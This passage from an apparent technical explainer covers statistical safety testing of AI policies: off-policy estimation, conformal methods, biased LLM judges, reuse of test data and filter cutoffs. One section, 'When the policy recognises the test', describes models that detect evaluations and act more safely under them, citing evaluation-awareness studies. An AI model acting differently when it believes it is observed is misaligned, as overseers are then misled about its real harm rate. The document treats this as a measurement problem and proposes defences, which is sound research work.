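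Thomas and colleagues note that without overlap, importance weighting underestimates a policy's performance. This error is tolerable for a reward, but for a cost it makes the policy look less harmful than it is. Developers can reverse the direction of the error by weighting the absence of harm, 1 − c, computing a lower bound on its average and subtracting that bound from 1. Unrecorded actions then count as certain harm, and the estimate for the policy with action C becomes 11.2%. The heavy tail also then tends to make the estimate of harm too high rather than too low. However, the bound is wider. For the policy that splits its choices evenly between A and B, the t bound from 10,000 records rises from 3.0% to 4.7%.

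### High-confidence policy improvement

Thomas and colleagues used these weights in a procedure with the same structure as the Seldonian one but a different test. The test compares a lower bound on the candidate's weighted reward with a minimum, usually the old policy's estimated performance. The algorithm chooses the candidate using a fifth of the logged episodes and tests it on the rest.

They compared three ways of computing the bound. The most cautious is a concentration inequality that caps weighted rewards at a chosen value. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also valid for the original one. Capping would be unsafe for an upper bound on cost. The other two are the t-test and a bootstrap, which resamples the data 2,000 times to see how much the average varies. Both can be wrong more often than the allowed rate, δ. In 100,000 trials on a skewed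 distribution resembling weighted rewards, with samples of 20 to 2,000 and an allowed error rate of 5%, the concentration inequality never failed. The t-test's error rate started well below 5% and approached it as samples grew, while the bootstrap's stayed near 5% throughout.

This caution requires more data. On Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, the concentration inequality needed 900 episodes to find an improvement, or 400 with cross-validation to limit overfitting. The bootstrap needed as few as 50. Another experiment used data from a Fortune 20 company to choose advertisements for visitors to a web page. No unsafe policy passed the test in the advertising experiment, and the error rate on Mountain Car stayed below 0.6%, well under the 5% allowed.

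The cross-validated version only considers mixtures of a new policy and the old one, which limits how far a small data set can mislead it. Mixing also keeps the weights down. In the example, an equal mixture of the two policies chooses A 70% of the time and B 30%. Its weights are 0.78 for A and 3 for B, and its harm rate is 1.9%, which is within the limit that the new policy would exceed. But it would need about 110,000 records for a 50% chance of passing the t-test.

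Changing the policy in steps also helps. Once a policy passes, the operator can run it and use its records to assess the next candidate, which will be more like that policy than like the original. On Mountain Car with 200 episodes, choosing a policy once gave an average performance of about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, while repeated small improvements gave 0.7 to 0.86. The version that produced these results reuses earlier test episodes in later tests, after they have influenced which candidates come up, so the guarantee is strict only until the policy first changes. Thomas and colleagues expected the resulting error to be small.

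### Insulin doses for a simulated patient

The limit in the earlier insulin experiment was that low blood sugar must not become more frequent. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety* describes how a medical researcher could set this limit without knowing which settings cause low blood sugar. The researcher looks at past blood sugar records and marks the ones with dangerous lows.

Seldonian Toolkit's *Seldonian reinforcement learning for safe diabetes treatment* works through a version of the problem with code. A calculator sets each dose as

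dose = carbohydrates / CR + (blood sugar − target) / CF

where CR and CF are settings that depend on the person. The old policy draws CR at random between 5 and 15 and CF between 15 and 25 each morning. A new policy draws them from a smaller square inside that range, with a third of its area. This guarantees overlap, and because each day involves a single choice of settings, no weights multiply. A day whose settings fall inside the smaller square has a weight of 3 and any other day has a weight of 0. (The tutorial uses a variant of importance sampling with lower variance in this setting.)

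At first the team let the algorithm choose the size of the square as well, and it shrank the square until only a few recorded days lay inside. A few lucky days can make a policy look excellent, so an algorithm that searches for the best estimate tends to choose regions with the least data. Penalties for small squares did not fully solve this problem, so the team fixed the size instead.

The data came from a simulator and covered up to 2,500 days for one virtual adult. The team ran 100 trials at each of ten data sizes, with δ = 0.05 and half the data kept for the safety test, and checked every result on 2,000 fresh simulated days. The algorithm began to return policies at about 15 days of data but needed about 1,000 days, nearly three years, to return one every time. None of the returned policies broke the constraint. An otherwise identical algorithm without the constraint or the safety test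 returned policies that broke it, even with up to 100 days of data. With no failures in 100 trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at each data size is 3%, below the 5% that δ allows.

Still, this was an easy case, and Seldonian Toolkit presents it only as a proof of concept. The team picked this virtual patient out of 30 because its blood sugar was less volatile. The reward already penalised low blood sugar, so the safe policies gave up no reward. The constraint compares a new policy with the old one's average penalty of −5.4, which came from 5,000 simulated days. A real patient's baseline would be much less certain.

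The constraint also differs from the one UMass Amherst describes, in that it limits an average penalty. In the code, this penalty grows with the fifth power of the distance below the target of 108 mg/dL (the printed formula omits the exponent). A reading of 72 adds a penalty of about 0.9, and a reading of 36 adds about 29. A policy could therefore pass with more frequent mild lows if it had fewer severe ones.

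### Choosing and testing on the same records

All these methods set aside some records for the test. *SNPL* tries to avoid setting records aside when there are many candidate policies and their effects are small compared with the noise. The policy that looks best on one half of the data then often fails on the other half. Every candidate could be tested on all the data, but the error probability would then have to cover thousands of tests.

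*SNPL* narrows the list using random noise. It computes a lower confidence bound for each candidate, adds noise to the bound, and keeps the candidate if the result exceeds a threshold that also includes noise. The noise makes the selection *stable*, a term from data privacy research meaning that replacing any one record changes the probability of any given shortlist by at most a small factor. Because the shortlist depends so little on individual records, it cannot overfit them much, and the same records can be used to test it at a slightly stricter error level. The algorithm returns the best candidate on the shortlist whose bounds all pass, or the existing policy if there is none.

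The main experiment in *SNPL* uses data from a large technology company that had sent text messages to users at random with probability 1/2. The aim was to increase user retention, with a guarantee that retention would not fall and that messaging costs would rise by at most 50%. There were 2,949 candidate policies, and the allowed error probability was 10%. Testing every policy against both requirements would leave an error probability of about one in 59,000 for each comparison. *SNPL* shortlisted at most ten policies and only had to lower the overall error level to about 8.1%, which leaves about one in 250 for each comparison.

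With 12,000 records and bounds valid at any sample size, *SNPL* found a passing policy in 99.3% of runs, compared with 34% for the best alternative. None of the policies *SNPL* returned counted as unsafe, although the "true" effects used in this check were estimates.

The experiment still split the data. The company had used all but about 13,000 of its roughly 1.2 million records to construct the candidates, and *SNPL* avoided only a further split of the remaining 1%. The noise that *SNPL* adds is worthwhile only when the data are already noisy, and the method does worse when effects are large enough to see easily. On synthetic data of that kind with 2,500 candidates, it found a passing policy in 20% of runs, compared with 51% for a method that chose on a quarter of the data and tested on the rest, and 54% for testing every candidate.

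### Harm compared with no treatment

Importance weighting recovers averages of recorded quantities, but Jin and Egami's individual limit depends on something the records don't contain. It caps the probability that a policy treats someone who would have done better untreated, and no record shows the same person's outcome both with and without treatment. A larger trial gives a more precise success rate for each group, but it still can't show which treated and untreated outcomes would occur in the same person.

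The two success rates do limit how many people the treatment can have harmed. Let outcomes be good or bad. Anyone harmed would have had a bad outcome with treatment *and* a good one without it, so the harmed share cannot exceed the share of either. For people with characteristics x, this gives

harmed share ≤ min{1 − μ₁(x), μ₀(x)}

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the rates of good outcomes with and without treatment. Jin and Egami's method, conformal policy learning, keeps this worst case within the limit α.

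It flags every person in the calibration data who *might* have been harmed: treated people with bad outcomes and untreated people with good ones. For each kind of person, it uses only the group in which flags are expected to be rarer. A model, trained on other data, ranks people by their predicted benefit relative to their worst-case risk. For a new person, the method then computes

p = (1 + flagged people ranked at least as high) / (1 + people in the calibration set)

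and treats the person if p ≤ α and the predicted benefit is positive. With 999 people in the calibration set and α = 2.5%, a new person gets the treatment if at most 24 flagged people rank as high or higher.

To see why this works, we can list the 999 people and the new one together, with everyone whom the treatment would harm at the top, in order of rank, and everyone else below. If all 1,000 are exchangeable, the new person has a 2.5% chance of being among the top 25. Someone whom the treatment would harm can receive it only if they are among those 25, because the flags cover everyone it would truly harm and usually others as well. So the probability that a new person is both treated and harmed is at most 2.5%.

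The safety guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate, though a poor model makes the policy less useful. The guarantee requires that the new person comes from the same population as the trial participants, that treating one person doesn't affect another, and that the trial assigned treatment at random with known probabilities. If those probabilities were unequal, importance weights correct for the difference. With ordinary records instead of a trial, analysts must have measured everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. Even then, the guarantee holds only approximately, in large samples, and only if either the model of who got treated or the model of outcomes is right. In simulations designed to make both models wrong, the harm rate moderately exceeded the limit.

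The guarantee is also weaker in one respect than a safety test's, because the 2.5% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new people. An unlucky calibration set can therefore produce a policy that harms more than 2.5% of people, and no δ limits how often this happens.

Jin and Egami applied the method to an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of a conspiracy theory they believed, while a control group had a neutral conversation with ChatGPT. A good outcome was a belief score below 50 out of 100 afterwards. Harm therefore meant that someone still believed the theory after the persuasive conversation but would not have after the neutral one. The limit was 2.5%, and the test set had 667 people.

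| Policy | People treated | Estimated worst-case harm | Good outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 667 | 3.9% | 27.4% |
| Conformal policy learning | 605 | 2.5% | 25.4% |
| Treat a random 2.5% | 16 | 0.1% | 10.4% |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0% | 10.0% |

The overall success rates alone imply that treating everyone could have harmed up to 10.0% of people, since that many had good outcomes without treatment. Accounting for personal characteristics lowers this upper bound to 3.9%. Jin and Egami conclude that treating everyone violates the 2.5% limit, but an upper bound of 3.9% is compatible with a true harm rate of zero. The estimated bound also has a standard error of 1.1 points, so the true bound may itself be below 2.5%.

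If the estimates are right, leaving 62 people untreated prevented at most about ten harms and led to 13 fewer good outcomes overall, although the data are too noisy to be sure of either number. An operator who cares only about the average outcome would treat everyone, but one who gives priority to not making anyone worse off might accept the loss, even without knowing whether the treatment would have harmed any of the 62.

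## Why might a policy pass the test and still exceed its limit?

With δ = 0.05, a safety test passes an unsafe policy at most 5% of the time. This holds only if the recorded costs measure the harm that the operator cares about, the test data had no influence on the policy, and the policy behaves in the test as it does in use. Any of these conditions can fail without leaving a trace in the test result. (A change in users' requests after release can also invalidate a result, but assume for now that the requests stay the same.)

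### When the measure of harm is biased

Human review is slow, so developers often have a second model, called a judge, label the responses. Suppose the assistant's true harm rate is 2.5%, and its judge misses 40% of harmful responses but never flags a harmless one. The judged rate is then 1.5%. With 1,000 test responses, the assistant passes about a quarter of the time. With 10,000, it passes 98% of the time, because more data make the estimate of the judged rate more precise without correcting the judge's errors. Chittepu and colleagues prove a guarantee for HC-RLHF that has the same weakness, because it covers only harm as their cost model scores it.

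A scorer can be very good at telling harmful responses from harmless ones and still get the rate of harmful responses wrong. A common measure of scorer quality is AUROC, the probability that a random harmful response gets a higher score than a random harmless one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Suppose 2 of 100 responses are harmful. A scorer that gives those two 0.9 and the rest 0.2 has an average score of 21.4%, while one that gives the two 0.3 and the rest 0 has an average of 0.6%. Both have a perfect AUROC because it depends only on the order of the scores, but whether the average meets a limit depends on their values.

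Han studied how such a bias affects training, where the Lagrange multiplier rises or falls depending on the scorer's average. The multiplier can settle between zero and its cap only when that average equals the limit ε. If the scorer overstates the true rate by b, the true rate is then ε − b. With a 10% limit, the true rate settles at 6% if the scorer overstates harm by 4 points, and at 14% if it understates harm by 4 points. The multiplier climbs to its cap if no policy can get as low as ε − b, and falls to zero if the policy's true rate is already below ε − b.

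Han produced all three outcomes by distorting the scores of a model called Jev, which answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. Raising each probability p to a power changes the average but not the order, so the AUROC stayed the same. The limit was 10%, and the last column gives averages over three training runs.

| State | Multiplier | True rate | Scores used in the constraint | Harm on held-out prompts |
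|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interior | Between zero and its cap | ε − b | Unchanged | 7.5% |
| Inactive | Zero | At most ε − b | Lowered (p³) | 12.2% |
| Saturated | At its cap | At least ε − b | Raised (p^0.3) | 7.1% |

Each distortion led to the predicted state in every run. Lowering the scores turned the constraint off, and harm was no lower than without a limit. Raising the scores gave the lowest harm of the three, but that result depended on the arbitrary cap on the multiplier rather than the 10% limit.

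Han's main experiment used a scorer with a natural bias. The policy was a small model that answers requests made of text and images (Qwen3-VL-2B), with a 10% limit on helping with harmful requests and another 10% limit on refusing harmless ones. The scorer, an open model with 4 billion parameters, ranked harmful responses well, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90. But its average predicted probability of refusal was 18% when the labelled rate was 2%, a bias of +0.16. With that bias, the scorer's estimate could meet the limit on refusals only if the true rate were −6%, so the multiplier on refusals kept climbing. This discouraged the model from refusing, which made the limit on harm harder to meet.

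Han corrected the scorer with an isotonic map, a step function that replaces raw scores with the rates found among labelled responses without reversing their order. Han used the corrected scores only in the constraint and its penalty, and kept the raw scores for the main reward because a step function gives many different responses the same score, which hides which is better.

On 1,037 adversarial held-out prompts, average harm over three runs was 8.9% with standard training and no limit, 7.6% with the limits and the uncorrected scorer, and 4.8% after the correction. Refusals stayed at or below 2% on 400 harmless queries. Even without a limit, the harm rate was below 10% because Han had deliberately picked difficult prompts for training. The correction made the constraint more effective at reducing harm, but these results don't show that it held harm at a chosen level on new prompts.

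With 200 labels per question, the correction left a bias of about one percentage point, which is tolerable under a 10% limit but is half of a 2% limit. The scorer's bias on harm also changed as the policy changed. It greatly underestimated harm early in training and did so less later. Labels on an older version's responses may therefore fail to correct a newer version's scores.

A correct scorer also doesn't help if the multiplier has no effect on the policy. GRPO, the standard training method in this setting, samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, and divides the difference by the group's spread. On harmful prompts, a larger multiplier increases the differences and the spread by the same factor, so it cancels out. In runs with this flaw, held-out harm was 10.2% even with the corrected scorer. The 7.6% and 4.8% figures come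 from a variant that standardises reward and cost separately before applying the multiplier. A held-out test can detect the harm from an ineffective multiplier, but not a failure caused by the judge's errors.

The harm rates in this experiment also came from a judge, Qwen3.8-Max. It never supplied a reward, but it labelled the responses used to fit the correction, so its errors could affect both training and evaluation. Han therefore repeated the correction with labels from a different model and got a similar result. One human annotator also labelled 200 responses without seeing the judges' labels. The annotator's labels agreed closely with the judge's (Cohen's κ was 0.85, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The annotator found 11.2% of responses harmful, compared with the judge's 9.9%.

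A second judge, which could also see the images, was stricter. For one run with the corrected scorer, it put the harm rate at 12.6% (95% interval 9.3% to 16.8%), compared with 7.1% from the first judge and 8.2% from Han's extrapolation from the annotator's labels. The correction reduced harm on all three measures, but only two of them put the rate below 10%, which is what a safety test has to establish.

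### Correcting a judge with human labels

Developers can correct a judged harm rate if they know how often the judge is wrong. Let p be the true harm rate, H the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and F the share of harmless responses that it flags. The share it flags overall is

J = F + (H − F) · p, and therefore p = (J − F) / (H − F)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, take this formula from Rogan and Gladen (1978). They estimate H and F from a sample that both people and the judge labelled, and compute a confidence interval that allows for errors in both that sample and the test data.

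Han's audit shows why false alarms matter so much when harm is rare. The judge flagged 72% of the responses that the annotator considered harmful, and the annotator agreed with 81% of its flags. With the 11.2% harm rate, these figures imply that F is about 2%. A policy that never did harm would therefore have a judged harm rate of about 2% and fail a test with a 2% limit. With these error rates, the judge overstates harm when the true rate is below about 7% and understates it above that.

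In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) build the correction into the safety test. They calculate the share that the judge would flag if harm were exactly at the limit α, which is F + (H − F) · α. They then subtract a margin for sampling error in the judge's labels and in the estimates of H and F. The policy passes if the share the judge flags is below the resulting threshold.

Suppose the judge has labelled 10,000 of the assistant's responses, and people have labelled another 1,000, of which 20 are harmful. On those 1,000, the judge flagged 90% of the harmful responses and 1% of the harmless ones. If 2% of responses were harmful, which is the limit, the judge would flag 2.78% of all responses. With a margin of 0.62 points, the assistant passes if the judge flags less than 2.16%, which corresponds to a harm rate of 1.3%. With the 1,000 human labels alone, the assistant would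 pass at an observed rate of 1.2%. The 10,000 automatic labels add almost nothing, mainly because the estimate of how often the judge flags harmless responses is uncertain. If the judge flagged only 0.1% of harmless responses, the assistant would pass at a harm rate of up to about 1.6%.

Lee and colleagues derive when a judge corrected with human labels gives a more precise estimate than those labels alone. If the judge is equally accurate on harmful and harmless responses, it has to be right about 98% of the time when the harm rate is 2%, and 99% of the time when the harm rate is 1%. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two responses, was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, though one was on an easier benchmark. Judges are improving, but for rare harms the budget may be better spent on human review.

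Feng and colleagues describe their guarantee as valid for finite samples, but their theorem adds error terms that disappear only as the samples grow. They acknowledge that the approximation may be poor for rare failures and suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds instead. Their main simulation used a limit of 25%, so it is weak evidence about a limit of 2%.

Another method, prediction-powered inference, takes the judge's average on the large set and adds the average difference between human and judge labels on the small one. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, it usually passed more of the safe policies than their own test did. But Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if harmful responses are more common in one set than in the other. Developers might create this imbalance by adding harmful examples to the human-labelled set to measure H better. The formula with H and F still works in that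 case, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both sets.

The method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) needs fewer human labels because it assumes limits on the judge's error rates. It accepts a minor bias, which may be reasonable for comparing models but could matter in a safety test with a small margin. No such method can correct mistakes in the human labels. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own method and adds that the correction may not protect groups missing from the calibration data. For example, if people labelled only English responses, the correction could hide the judge's failure to detect harmful ones in Swahili.

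Feng and colleagues also warn developers not to choose a judge using the same human labels they use to correct it. The judge that looks best on those labels is probably a little worse than it looks, and the same is true of policies.

### When developers reuse the test data

Suppose 20 candidate policies have harm rates exactly at the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Policies slightly above the limit pass almost as often. When candidates share test data, their results are not independent, because similar candidates tend to pass or fail together. If all 20 were identical, the chance that any passes would be only 5%. Developers seldom know how strongly their candidates' results are correlated.

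The problem gets worse if developers learn from each failure. Suppose the assistant gives 25 harmful responses in a test of 1,000 prompts and fails. The developers then train the next version to refuse those 25 prompts. That version might pass the same test with no harmful responses, even if its harm rate on new requests is still 2.5%.

The same thing can happen without anyone looking at individual cases. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, generated 20,000 examples with 10,000 random attributes each and assigned the labels by coin toss, so no classifier could be more than 50% accurate on new cases. They split the examples evenly into a training set and a held-out set, kept the attributes that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both, and combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations into a classifier.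 It was over 63% accurate on the held-out set because it combined hundreds of attributes selected for their tiny accidental correlations with the labels. Cross-validation would not have solved this, because it would have used the same data to choose the attributes and to assess the result.

*Certify, Report, or Refuse* divides δ equally among the tests. This is called the **Bonferroni correction**, and it works however similar the candidates are. With 20 tests, each one gets δ = 0.0025, and the assistant may give at most 8 harmful responses in 1,000 instead of 12. A policy with a true rate of 1% then has a 33% chance of passing instead of 79%, and the developers need a little over 2,000 test responses to bring that chance back to 79%.

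On its own, the correction doesn't protect against developers who read the failures, because the version that refuses the 25 known prompts would pass the stricter test too. It does work if developers learn only whether each candidate passed and stop at the first pass. Before the seventh test, for example, they know only that six candidates have failed, so they could have chosen the seventh before testing began.

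Dwork and colleagues prove more generally that the error probability of a test grows at most in proportion to the number of sequences of answers that developers could have received before it. If developers continue after one pass in search of a more useful policy, there are 20 possible sequences before the twentieth test (19 failures, or one pass in any of 19 positions). If they also learn the number of harmful responses each time, there are far too many sequences for the result to be useful. This is a reason to have someone outside the development team hold the test data and report only "pass" or "fail".

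Testing each candidate on fresh data prevents developers from fitting a policy to the test, even if they read every failure. But the 64% chance of at least one false pass applies to 20 independent tests, so developers still need to divide δ among them. Reviewing 20 sets of about 2,000 responses each would take about 700 hours at one minute per response.

The wide margin that HC-RLHF uses in training does not replace either precaution. Chittepu and colleagues added the margin partly because training compares many versions of a model on the candidate data. The guarantee covers only one safety test, so if that test returns "No Solution Found" and the developers retrain and test again on the same safety data, they have to account for the second test separately.

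**The reusable holdout** is Dwork and colleagues' way of answering many questions with one held-out set. The developers have full access to the training data but can query the held-out data only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each candidate, the algorithm compares the training average with the held-out average. If the difference is below a threshold plus random noise, it returns the training average, which the developers already know. If the difference is larger, it returns the held-out average with more noise added and subtracts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

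As in *SNPL*, the noise limits the influence of any single case, so developers can't gradually fit their policies to the held-out set. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% accuracy. The number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of bad hypotheses Thresholdout can handle grows only with the square of that size.

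Thresholdout's guarantee is generous in theory but needs an enormous amount of data. For 20 candidates, a budget of 20, an error of at most half a percentage point and a failure probability of 5%, the constants in Dwork and colleagues' theorem require about nine billion held-out responses. Dwork and colleagues say the values in their proof are not meant for direct use, and their experiment used a larger threshold of 0.04 with 10,000 held-out examples. That threshold is too coarse for a 2% limit, because if the assistant's harm rate were 1% on training data and 4% on held-out data, Thresholdout would usually return 1%. A developer with a few dozen candidates is better off with pass-or-fail answers and a divided δ.

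### When the policy recognises the test

Even a fresh test set with perfect labels can give a misleading result if the policy behaves differently during tests. This can happen without any intention to deceive. If test prompts have a recognisable style and the policy learned in training to be careful with prompts in that style, it will look safer in the test than it is in use.

Suppose the assistant gives harmful responses to 1% of the requests that it takes for tests and to 3% of all others. It recognises 80% of test prompts and mistakes 10% of real requests for tests. Its harm rate is then 1.4% in the test and 2.8% in use. With 10,000 test responses, it would almost certainly pass. The difference between the two rates is

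(0.8 − 0.1) × (3% − 1%) = 1.4 percentage points

The test's accuracy depends on how well the policy can distinguish tests from real use and how much this changes its behaviour. If the policy can't distinguish them, or behaves the same way in both, the test remains accurate.

There is now plenty of evidence on the first factor. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of six models, and in all six the classifiers could separate test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. This shows that the activations contain information about whether a prompt is a test, but not that the models act on it.

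In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open-weight models to classify 500 conversations as tests or real use. Twenty-four models did better than chance, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Training a model to follow instructions improved its score by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in size added about 0.07. Part of this ability depended on format. When prompts paired benchmark formatting with real purposes and casual formatting with test purposes, the best score fell to 0.622, and some models that had done well dropped to about chance.

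The evidence on behaviour is harder to interpret. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful prompts under different framings and used another model to judge whether the 35 complied.

| Framing | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 18.0% |
| "A grader will assess your response" | 13.2% |
| "This is a real situation" | 12.2% |

Mentioning a grader made the models safer by 4.8 points, but telling them that the situation was real made them safer by 5.8 points. The models may have become more careful because both prompts drew attention to consequences, rather than because they were being tested. Nayan and colleagues say that benchmark results overstate safety in use, yet on average their models complied slightly more often under the grader framing than under the real one. Presenting a request as hypothetical increased compliance by up to 30 points in one model, so a policy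 that treats tests as hypothetical could look more harmful in a test than it is in use.

Averages also hide large differences between models. Under the grader and real-situation framings, compliance in individual models fell by up to 44 points. Nayan and colleagues checked 15 correlations between their measures. The only significant one was a strong negative correlation (−0.79) between how well a model recognised tests and how well it resisted safety framing. The two factors may therefore be linked, but a correlation across models doesn't give the size of the second factor for any one policy, so an operator still has to measure it. The models were mostly small, and a sentence announcing a grader is a much cruder cue than those a large model might notice on its own.

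The choice of judge also affected how many of the 140 framing effects were statistically significant. There were 21 when a language model judged the responses, but only one when the team classified them with a simple keyword search.

When a policy can recognise tests, test cases and real cases are not exchangeable, because the cues that identify a test are part of the input and are rarer in use. The test responses can still be independent draws, and the upper confidence bound is still valid for the policy's behaviour under test conditions, but it may not hold in deployment. Reweighting the test cases could in principle correct for this if developers knew the cues and the test set contained enough cases without them. If every test prompt carries a cue, reweighting can't show what the policy does without one.

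### How far tests on real traffic help

Developers can remove many of the cues by sampling requests from the assistant's logs, with users' permission, and running the candidate on them. This works well for single questions. In longer conversations, the later logged messages reply to the old policy and may make no sense after the candidate's first response. The mismatch might also be a cue to the candidate that it is being tested.

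A stricter version of the test runs the candidate alongside the current policy on live requests and hides its output from users. For a policy that only writes text, the test conditions can then be nearly identical to real use. An agent that sends emails or changes files is harder to test this way, because developers have to prevent its actions from taking effect. If they replace the real email server with an imitation, the agent may be able to tell that it is being tested.

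A limited release matches deployment most closely. The candidate serves a small share of users, and reviewers label a random sample of its responses. This removes the difference between test and use, but it exposes people to the harm the test was supposed to prevent. If 3% of responses are harmful, collecting 10,000 responses will produce about 300 harmful ones. That may be acceptable for mildly bad advice but not for instructions on making a weapon. It therefore makes sense to start with prepared prompts and replayed requests, and to release the candidate to a few users only if it passes.

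Developers can also estimate the effect of test recognition by giving the policy pairs of prompts that make the same request with and without signs of a test. Nayan and colleagues use the difference in a safety measure between these matched contexts, which they call the Safety Validity Gap, as their main statistic. If the assistant's harm rate is one percentage point higher without the signs, an operator could require the upper bound on the harm rate in an ordinary test to be at most 1% instead of 2%, with some allowance for error in the estimated gap. However, the estimate covers only the cues the developers thought to remove.

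Testing on real traffic doesn't fix judge errors or overfitting to the test. A judge that misses four in ten harmful responses to prepared prompts may miss as many in real conversations. A log of real requests also becomes less useful as a test each time developers study the failures, revise the policy and test again.

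## How is a cutoff chosen so that harm stays below the limit?

Developers choose the filter's cutoff before the safety test, using the calibration data. For each calibration request, they need the assistant's draft response, the filter's score for that draft and a reviewer's verdict on whether the draft is harmful. Reviewers also have to label the drafts that the current filter would block, because otherwise developers couldn't tell how much harm a laxer cutoff would let through.

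Suppose the developers label 1,000 drafts and find 60 harmful ones, so the harm rate without a filter would be about 6%. The highest cutoff that releases at most 20 of the harmful drafts, or 2% of the 1,000, is slightly too lax for a 2% limit. A cutoff chosen this way leads to a harm rate of 2.1% on new requests, averaged over many calibration sets.

### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a rule that corrects for this. It selects the least restrictive cutoff λ for which

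n/(n+1) · R̂(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α

where n is the number of calibration cases, R̂(λ) is their average loss at that cutoff, and B is the largest possible loss. (λ is a cutoff here, not the Lagrange multiplier used in training.) For the assistant, the loss is 1 if a draft is harmful and the filter releases it, and 0 otherwise, so B = 1. The second term allows for the possibility that the next request turns out as badly as it can.

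With n = 1,000 and α = 2%, a cutoff that releases k harmful drafts meets the condition if (k + 1)/1,001 is at most 0.02. This fraction is 1.998% for k = 19 and 2.098% for k = 20, so the filter may release at most 19 harmful drafts. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) gives the same rule as a maximum of ⌊(n + 1)α⌋ − 1 bad releases, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. To apply the rule, the developers sort the 60 harmful drafts by score and find the 20th lowest. If its score is 0.64, the filter blocks everything that scores 0.64 or more.

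This works for much the same reason as Jin and Egami's rule for deciding whom to treat. If the developers also knew the new request's label, they would pick the least restrictive cutoff that releases at most 20 harmful drafts out of the 1,001. Under exchangeability, the chance that the new draft is one of those released harmful drafts would then be at most 20 in 1,001. Their actual cutoff is at least as strict, because it allows for the possibility that the new draft is harmful and gets released. A stricter cutoff never releases a harmful draft that a looser one blocks, so the chance stays below 2%.

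The correction matters most when data are scarce. With fewer than 49 calibration cases, 1/(n + 1) exceeds a 2% limit, so the filter must block everything. A limit of one in 100,000 requires at least 99,999 cases, and with that minimum the filter cannot release any of the harmful drafts among them.

As with a safety test, developers have to freeze the policy and the filter before choosing the cutoff. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (Si, Jang and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy and its cutoff together, adjusting the cutoff after every episode. Because the guarantee depends on the policy converging during training, it then freezes the policy and recomputes the cutoff on a held-out calibration set.

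### Guarantees on average and with high probability

Like Jin and Egami's rule, conformal risk control keeps harm within the limit only on average over calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration cases, the assistant's true harm rate at the chosen cutoff has about a 47% chance of exceeding 2% and a 5% chance of exceeding about 2.8%.

An experiment by Angelopoulos and colleagues illustrates this with a model that outlines polyps in images of the gut. The loss was the share of polyp pixels the model missed, and the limit was 10%. They chose a cutoff using 1,000 images, measured the loss on 781 others and repeated this for 1,000 random splits. The average loss was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly normally distributed, the loss exceeded 10% in about 45% of the splits, although some of the variation between splits came from the small test sets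 rather than the cutoffs.

Other methods, such as risk-controlling prediction sets and Learn then Test, guarantee with probability 1 − δ that the cutoff chosen from the particular calibration set keeps the harm rate within the limit. They require an upper confidence bound on the harm rate to be within the limit, instead of adding B/(n + 1). For the assistant, this bound can be the exact binomial bound from the safety test, which allows at most 12 harmful releases in 1,000 when δ = 0.05.

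| Rule | Harmful drafts it may release in 1,000 | Average harm rate in use | Chance that the harm rate in use exceeds 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 19 | 2.0% | 47% |
| Exact bound with δ = 0.05 | 12 | 1.3% | 3.8% |

Developers can try hundreds of cutoffs on the same data without dividing δ among them, although they must divide it when they test several policies. *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, the paper on tool calls, includes a proof of why this works. The harm rate never falls as the cutoff becomes laxer, so the true rate crosses 2% at only one point. The rule selects a cutoff beyond that point only if the calibration data make the crossing point itself look safe, and the probability of this is at most δ, however many cutoffs the developers try.

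The high-probability guarantee is the better choice for an operator who sets a cutoff once and keeps it for months. An operator who recalibrates every week, or who runs hundreds of similar systems, may accept the average one, because overshoots and undershoots then offset each other. (They do not offset each other for the users of one particular system.)

Developers who plan to run a safety test afterwards should calibrate to a stricter target than the test's harm limit. Suppose the limit is 2%, and the assistant's developers apply conformal risk control to their 3,000 calibration requests with a target of 2%, which allows 59 harmful releases. The true rate is then close to 2%, and the system has only about a 12% chance of passing the safety test on the other 3,000 requests. With a cutoff based on the exact bound, the chance is about one half. If they use conformal risk control with a target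 of 1% and keep the test's limit at 2%, the chance is about 98%.

### When a stricter cutoff increases the measured harm

The proof for conformal risk control assumes that tightening the cutoff never adds harm. This is true of the share of *requests* that lead to a harmful response, but the share of *released responses* that are harmful can rise. Suppose that at a cutoff of 0.7 the filter releases 900 responses, 18 of them harmful (2%). Tightening the cutoff to 0.6 blocks 2 of the harmful responses and 198 harmless ones. That leaves 16 harmful responses out of 700, or 2.3%.

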